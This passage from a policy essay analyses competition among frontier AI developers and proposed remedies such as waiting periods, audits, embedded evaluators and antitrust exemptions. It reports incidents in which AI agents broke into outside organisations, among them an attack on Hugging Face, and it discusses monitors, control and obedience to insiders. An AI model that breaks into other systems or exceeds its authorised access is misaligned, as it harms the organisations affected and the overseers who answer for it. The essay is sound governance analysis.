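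Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI, a rival, had reported one. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything, so without OpenAI's report the break-ins might have stayed hidden much longer. Amodei has since urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. A monopolist could also search its old records, but it would have no competitor's disclosure to prompt it.

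Rivals have a motive to question each other's claims. Anthropic's report lists several ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, most of them to Anthropic's advantage. The comparison gives customers and officials questions to ask OpenAI, even though they can discount it as self-interested. Unlike most universities and regulators, rivals also have the expertise and computing power to check a claim. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for alignment in a pilot exercise.

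Rivals will check each other's systems only to a limited extent. They see each other's released models, not the internal ones involved in some of the worst incidents. They may also keep quiet about problems they find if they have similar ones, since a scandal about one developer's agents makes customers nervous about everyone's.

Independent evaluators can get more access, but only on the developer's terms. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, without payment, and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts. Their review covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but not the earlier incidents in training. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out or check its claims. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the evaluators' report, though they state that it removed nothing important without a note in the text. OpenAI's own account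 therefore remains the main evidence of why staff let the tests continue.

METR's later assessment of Anthropic had similar problems. Pistillo and colleagues call it the most extensive independent assessment to date, yet most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the published version. METR had also planned to verify how much compute Anthropic spent on safety, but that check was dropped midway.

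Independent evaluators have a little bargaining power as long as there are several developers. If one company refuses access, they can work with another, and the refusal looks bad by comparison. A sole developer could set its own terms, and an evaluator that objected would have no other frontier system to study. Concentration would therefore remove rivals and, unless a government guaranteed access, also weaken evaluators.

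### When the system obeys the wrong person

Restricting a system to what its developer has authorised protects the public only if the developer authorises the right things. A perfectly controlled system would help a chief executive spy on opponents as readily as it would help with accounting. Solving the technical problem of control could therefore make concentrated power more dangerous, because insiders could rely on the system to obey them.

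As with AI-enabled coups, more developers would mean more insiders who might tamper with a system, but also more rivals able to resist them. With a single developer, investigators might have to rely on the same system the insider had tampered with. A monopolist could reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve sensitive uses, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it did.

### Whether a company is free to stop

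A developer also needs control over its own decisions, and how much it has depends on what it wants to stop. By 25 July OpenAI had shut down the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The model was an internal prototype with no customers, so OpenAI lost research time but no sales. Pausing the training of a future model is harder. Withdrawing a model that customers already use is harder still, and none of the pauses of 2026 involved that.

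On paper, Anthropic could afford to stop completely. Even if it sold nothing for a year, the roughly $131 billion it had on hand would cover the $70.7 billion due under its contracts and leave about $60 billion for salaries and other expenses. Its founders could outvote shareholders who objected, but lenders and suppliers would probably start asking for better terms within weeks. OpenAI, whose losses exceed its revenue, would need its investors' help much sooner.

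Customers also limit this freedom, though less visibly. A company that uses a model to write marketing copy can cope with its withdrawal, but a hospital or a payment network may have rebuilt its work around the model. If the fault is only in the newest model, developers can reduce the disruption by keeping an older one running. If all their models share the fault, they have to choose between an immediate disruption that everyone will notice and a danger that may never materialise, and most managers would find it hard to choose the disruption.

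A state contract could strengthen or weaken a developer's control of its system. A defence ministry that depends on a model may press the developer to keep it running, and the developer may hesitate to upset its largest customer. But the ministry also has more reason than most customers to worry about a system that exceeds its limits, and more power to insist on a repair. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the government has another supplier. If there is only one developer, stopping the model would also stop the government's own work, whereas with several, the government can switch to a second while the first fixes its system.

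A dominant company might be less free to stop than its market position suggests. It could postpone its next model without losing customers to a rival, but it would find it harder than a less dominant company to withdraw a model already in use. Switching that model off would hurt every customer at once, so the company would be under enormous pressure to keep it running.

A dominant company would also have fewer reasons to use whatever freedom it had to slow down. Most of the slowdowns of 2026 followed accidents, and the worst accidents became known only because outsiders revealed them. A monopolist that suppressed an embarrassing test result would be less likely to be caught, because no competitor could reproduce the result with a similar model.

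However, checking a developer's claims takes less capability than competing with it. A company six months behind the leader cannot win the leader's customers, but it may still be able to test the leader's released model, repeat its experiments and recognise a misleading report. A moderate lead could therefore give the leader time to be careful while others can still check its work. This would be difficult to sustain if AI systems did most of the research, because a company six months behind could then be too far behind to understand what it was checking.

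## How proposed remedies affect both dynamics

The simplest remedy is for one company to slow down alone, which needs neither a law nor an agreement, but in Gan's model this achieves much less than a common rule for all developers. If one of three developers cuts its research share from 50 per cent of compute to 0.06 per cent, the level the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas the same limit on all three would reduce it to 6 per cent. A milder cut does little better in proportion: a developer that reduces its share to 10 per cent alone achieves 30 per cent of what a common limit of 10 per cent would.

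When one developer cuts back, its rivals may not slow down. In the model, a small cut by one developer slows the others only if the prize for leadership is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each developer keeps anyway, where N is the number of developers. With two developers this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. With three it is 3, which is the ratio Gan uses, so a small cut has no effect on rivals. With four it is 8, so at Gan's ratio the other three would speed up.

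Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a company that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. But competitors are hard to convince. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, which gives them reason to doubt future pledges.

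### A waiting period between models

Amodei wants legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the period. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period.

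A waiting period limits how many times a year AI can help build better AI. If each generation has to wait 90 days before it works on the next, there can be only about four rounds a year, however fast the AI works. A 60-day wait allows about six, and a 14-day wait about 26. The rule also becomes stricter as progress speeds up. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, a 90-day wait leaves researchers with models that can handle tasks about 60 per cent as long as the newest model can. If it doubled every month, the figure would be about an eighth.

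In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. By comparison, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining is estimated to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

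These estimates are very uncertain. The ones for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, but Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under his version, a company could avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, unless the law compared each model with the last one that had completed its waiting period.

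The wait could make systems more predictable if developers use it for testing. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 uses. At 10,000 attempts a week, as in the earlier example, testers have an 18 per cent chance of seeing it within 14 days and a 72 per cent chance within 90. The wait also gives staff time to notice a fault before it carries over to the next model.

The 90-day wait limits concentration of power less than it first appears to, because it postpones a runaway lead without shrinking it. In the earlier example of a self-sustaining loop, a four-month head start grew into a 32-fold gap. With the wait, the gap is only fourfold when the rival reaches the level at which research speeds up. But the rival then has to wait too, and three months later the gap reaches 32-fold. Competitors and governments could still use the extra three months to respond.

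A waiting period has the advantage of placing little burden on small companies. A developer well behind the frontier would presumably not have to wait, and one that did would not need a large compliance department. An inspector would still have to check what the company's own researchers were using, since customers cannot see that.

### A limit set by what people can follow

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have proposed limiting how far AI systems may get ahead of people. This is attractive because it would tie the pace of development to human understanding rather than to a fixed period, such as 90 days, in which people might learn nothing.

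The difficulty is finding a measure. One candidate is the share of AI agents' work that people review. At Anthropic, people read about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that its monitors flag. A rule requiring them to read one in 100 would make the company review 20 times as many or run fewer agents. The company could also comply by setting its monitors to flag a twentieth as many transcripts, which would make it less safe.

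Another possible remedy is to require companies to take smaller steps if their staff repeatedly fail to predict models' abilities before training. This would act directly on unpredictable capabilities, which few other remedies do. But companies would have to give their forecasts to an outsider in advance, and they might still learn to forecast only what the test measured.

### Audits without a speed limit

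On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and it sets no penalties.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. Fourth, an independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

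The internal team and the board committee could make a company more likely to act on early warnings, which OpenAI failed to do before the attack on Hugging Face. The effect of the outside audit is harder to judge because the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor or method, and it does not have to publish the results.

In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, because every developer still gains as much from speed as before. Audits could reduce the danger by making developers put more compute into safety. But if all three developers raised their safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, they would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. With a research rule shared by all three, the same safety share would cut the chance to 4 per cent.

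The model probably overestimates how much developers would speed up, because devoting 25 per cent of compute to safety and 75 per cent to research leaves none for customers, and a real company could not give up all its revenue. Gan also acknowledges that the model does not measure how well the monitoring works, so audits might improve control more than these figures suggest.

Congress is considering compulsory measures. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to shut them down. Both bills would strengthen control, but a developer could comply and still work as fast as it liked until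 an emergency.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei has also called for embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a developer. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that organisations such as METR would have continuing access to internal systems, training processes and safety practices, much as employees do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this access. Mowshowitz, responding to Amodei's second essay, writes that they have let evaluators in but have not given them full access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

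A common rule would be hard to enforce without evaluators, although evaluators alone do not slow anyone down. In Gan's model, a rule that everyone obeys keeps developers level with one another, so a company that secretly speeds up still improves its odds of winning. An evaluator who can see the training schedule could catch this early. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether restraint lasts can depend on early detection.

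What the evaluators tell rivals also affects the race. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that companies compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners if they learn they are close. Armstrong and colleagues' result that openness adds to the danger therefore holds only when a lead is highly decisive. An evaluator could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a company has kept to the rule, not how good its unreleased model is.

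Embedded evaluators could also preserve some outside checking in an industry with only one or two developers. But if one organisation evaluated every developer, it would miss the same kinds of problems at all of them, and a spy who infiltrated it could learn the whole industry's secrets.

### Permission to coordinate

An agreement among companies to slow down may break antitrust law. Holland & Knight warns that it could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing law partly protects some joint research and standard-setting. Gan explains that the Department of Justice applies a rule of reason to qualifying projects, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition.

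Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

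Much of this sharing may already be legal. OpenAI said in September that it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any developer with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy statement under which companies can share technical information about cyber threats with little legal risk.

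That precedent does not settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases, and the Banks and Schiff proposal, as reported, does not cover such coordination. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that some companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The narrow exemption would remove a small legal risk without slowing the race, while the broad one could slow it but would give the companies much more power.

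A slowdown can be profitable even if it makes nobody safer. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month until the next one replaces it. A company that launches a new model every six months makes $2 billion a year. If all the companies agree to launch once a year instead and keep their customers, each makes $7 billion. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this agreement from one motivated by safety.

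Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, is suspicious of exemptions for this kind of reason. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* quotes him as saying that the companies' requests sound like "moat digging", meaning that the companies want barriers against challengers. Gan thinks regulators can treat standards for safety and research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but adds that the model does not prove an exemption harmless. A speed limit set by law would avoid much of the difficulty, because each company could obey it without making an agreement with its rivals.

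Cooperation can also speed up the race. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models developers that share compute, data and research results. These deals bring deployment closer and leave less time for safety work. The paper suggests charging a fee on each deal and spending it on alignment research. This works only if the research does not also make the models much more capable; otherwise, arranging more deals can add to the danger. An exemption for "safety cooperation" would therefore have to specify what companies may share.

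### Fewer companies or a public one

Of the proposed remedies, consolidation most directly trades the problem of unpredictable capabilities for that of concentrated power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it improves welfare in some circumstances, and Gan's model also supports having fewer developers. But a merger that turned three equal companies into two would raise the HHI, a measure of market concentration, from about 3,300 to 5,000.

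Limiting companies' resources is another option, but in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues it lowers the risk only above the critical market size. A cap on compute could therefore make a crowded industry safer but become harmful if mergers reduced the number of companies below that size. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. It is unclear how many real companies the critical size corresponds to, so a regulator would have to guess which policy to apply.

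The essay *Should there be just one western AGI project?* discusses merging all the Western projects. A merger would reduce racing among them, and one project's secrets might be easier to protect than those of several. But the United States might then speed up or slow down relative to China, and China might speed up in response. A merger would also end races to the top on safety, and the essay considers whether these do more good than races to the bottom do harm.

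A single project would need protection against its own leaders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends detailed plans for responding to internal power grabs. It also recommends board-approved limits on the authority of AI systems that do research, and closer oversight as those systems speed up the work. These precautions are sensible, but the people most likely to seize power might also be in charge of the response plans.

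A government could instead set up a public project alongside the private companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public competitor can make the others more careful. In the earlier numerical example, a company raced because it could expect −6 from winning and −12 from letting a rival win. If a public project had only a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, instead of 40 per cent, the company could expect −1.5 from letting it win, and would prefer that to winning itself.

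A public AI project works as a remedy only if it has a real chance of winning. A project that is too slow leaves the companies racing each other as before, and one fast enough to compete might face the same temptation to cut corners. It would also need an enormous budget to keep up with the leading companies. If it succeeded, it would shift power from companies to the state, which might be an improvement only if courts and legislatures could supervise the project.

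### Publishing everything at once

In Gan's model, developers also stop racing if each immediately publishes everything it learns about improving capabilities. Publishing removes both incentives to race. No developer can get ahead, and the hazard externality disappears because a developer with two rivals gets only a third of the usual benefit from its own speed, which matches the third of the danger it bears. Each developer therefore weighs benefit against danger as the whole industry would, and slows to the pace of the common rule.

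According to Gan, real releases fall short of this ideal because companies publish late and keep some research private, and because their findings also reach foreign rivals. Even a short delay brings back part of the contest. On Gan's figures, a three-month head start raises a developer's chance of winning from a third to about 39 per cent. Private research also gives the developer a reason to speed up again.

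Another assumption in the model is that publishing hurts a developer only through its effect on the shared frontier. If a real company spent $10 billion on a discovery, publishing it would give away much of the advantage the company had paid for. The company might then do less research, which would also slow the race, or look for research it could hide.

Publishing research findings is one of the few remedies that could reduce both racing and concentration. Newcomers could start from the best methods known, and developers could use each other's results to forecast their own models' abilities. Publication would probably weaken control, though, because more people could build dangerous systems. A company that publishes its findings but keeps its weights private can still switch off its own model, but not a similar one that somebody else builds from those findings.

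### Who would benefit from the rules

Critics accuse the largest developers of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to serve the companies the rules are supposed to restrain. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, has made a similar charge. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Some smaller technology companies also worry that an exemption would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

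Trump has dismissed the calls for regulation on the opposite grounds, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. The critics would presumably answer that these leaders expect the rules to bankrupt other companies.

The best argument that rules favour large developers is that compliance has fixed costs. If audits and security cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than a tenth of 1 per cent of its revenue on them, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Rules can also create a shortage of assessors. In the newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the pseudonymous amuseonx warns that if only a few organisations can assess models, new companies could run out of money while waiting.

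The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this by setting different duties for different companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that companies that only use other people's models have the lightest duties. amuseonx notes that only the largest developers would have to pay for ongoing independent assessment, and that government auditors would check every year whether there were enough assessors.

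But protecting small companies can leave dangerous systems less closely supervised. A developer is in the top group only if its revenue exceeds $5 billion and it has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A start-up that had spent $20 billion on a frontier model and sold nothing would not qualify, so it would escape the continuing assessment. Lawmakers could close this gap by basing the strictest duties on capability alone, but a small company with an exceptionally good model would then have to bear the full cost.

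Supporters of regulation also have replies to the charge about motives. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a company may sincerely want a common rule, because it would no longer have to sacrifice safety to keep up. Amodei has opposed weaker liability for harm and a federal law that stops states from going further, both of which a company seeking regulatory capture might want. The industry has not always welcomed regulation either. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump put off signing an order with a 90-day government review of powerful models after objections from the industry and from Sacks. The version he signed allows 30 days for the review.

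The companies may not be sincere, but a rule's effect doesn't depend on its supporters' motives. A waiting period that applies only at the frontier restrains the leading companies even if they proposed it to look good, while a well-intentioned licensing system still protects them if it has too few assessors. The details of the rules will matter more, and they are still changing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of recursive self-improvement and let stricter state laws stand.

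### Rules that stop at the border

The AI Futures Project makes the opposite criticism, that the proposed American rules are too weak without an agreement with China. Lifland supports risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and thinks a waiting period is promising but should be longer. He would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than block models that reach certain capabilities. But he believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

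He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks AI has great benefits, that companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He wants coordination with China, but also export controls on chips. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down.

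The disagreement is mostly about how long safety research needs. In Gan's model, a common rule lengthens the takeoff by 51 months. This would support Lifland, but it is not independent evidence because Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, a shorter slowdown might be enough. Even that may be longer than the lead, since the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind on Epoch's index. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up a lead of that size.

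This comparison is too pessimistic if followers depend on the leaders. Chinese developers that learn from American models would have less to learn if those models improved more slowly. Tighter chip controls could also lengthen the American lead. Lau and colleagues report that one bill before Congress would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. But such controls would protect American developers from competition and might make China less willing to agree to a slowdown.

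International competition also makes some domestic remedies conflict. Immediate publication would remove the incentive to race, but it would help Chinese developers as well as American ones, so a US government that wanted to preserve its lead would have to forbid it. An international limit on the speed of development would ease this conflict, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests research on chips with built-in controls to make such checks possible.

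| Remedy | Speed | Predictability | Concentration | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company slows down alone | Rivals slow partly or not at all | Better for its own models | Rivals may gain market share | Better at that company |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Months slower, with a cap on AI-driven research | More time to test each model | Postpones a runaway lead and costs small companies little | More time to catch faults before a successor inherits them |
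| Limit on how far AI outruns people | Slows companies that outrun their staff | Could reward accurate forecasts | Large companies can afford more reviewers | Stronger if outsiders do the measuring |
| White House Accord | No limit | Better if auditors are strict | Little effect while voluntary | Warnings more likely to reach the board |
| Embedded evaluators | No limit, but make one enforceable | Outsiders learn more | Some outside checking survives with few developers | Faults harder to hide |
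| Narrow antitrust exemption | No limit | Companies learn from each other's incidents | Some risk of collusion | Faster response to shared threats |
| Broad antitrust exemption | Slower if companies keep their word | More time to test | High risk of a cartel | Easier to stop without falling behind |
| Fewer companies | Slower at home, unclear against China | Fewer rival models to learn from | Much higher | More time but fewer outside checks |
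| Cautious public project | Slower if it might win | Better if it shares its results | Power moves to the state | Depends on courts and legislatures |
| Immediate publication of findings | Slower in theory, but foreign rivals benefit | Better forecasts | Entry becomes easier | More people can build dangerous systems |
| Agreement with China | Could last for years if both sides can check it | More time to test | Depends on who may still develop AI | Less pressure to keep a faulty system running |
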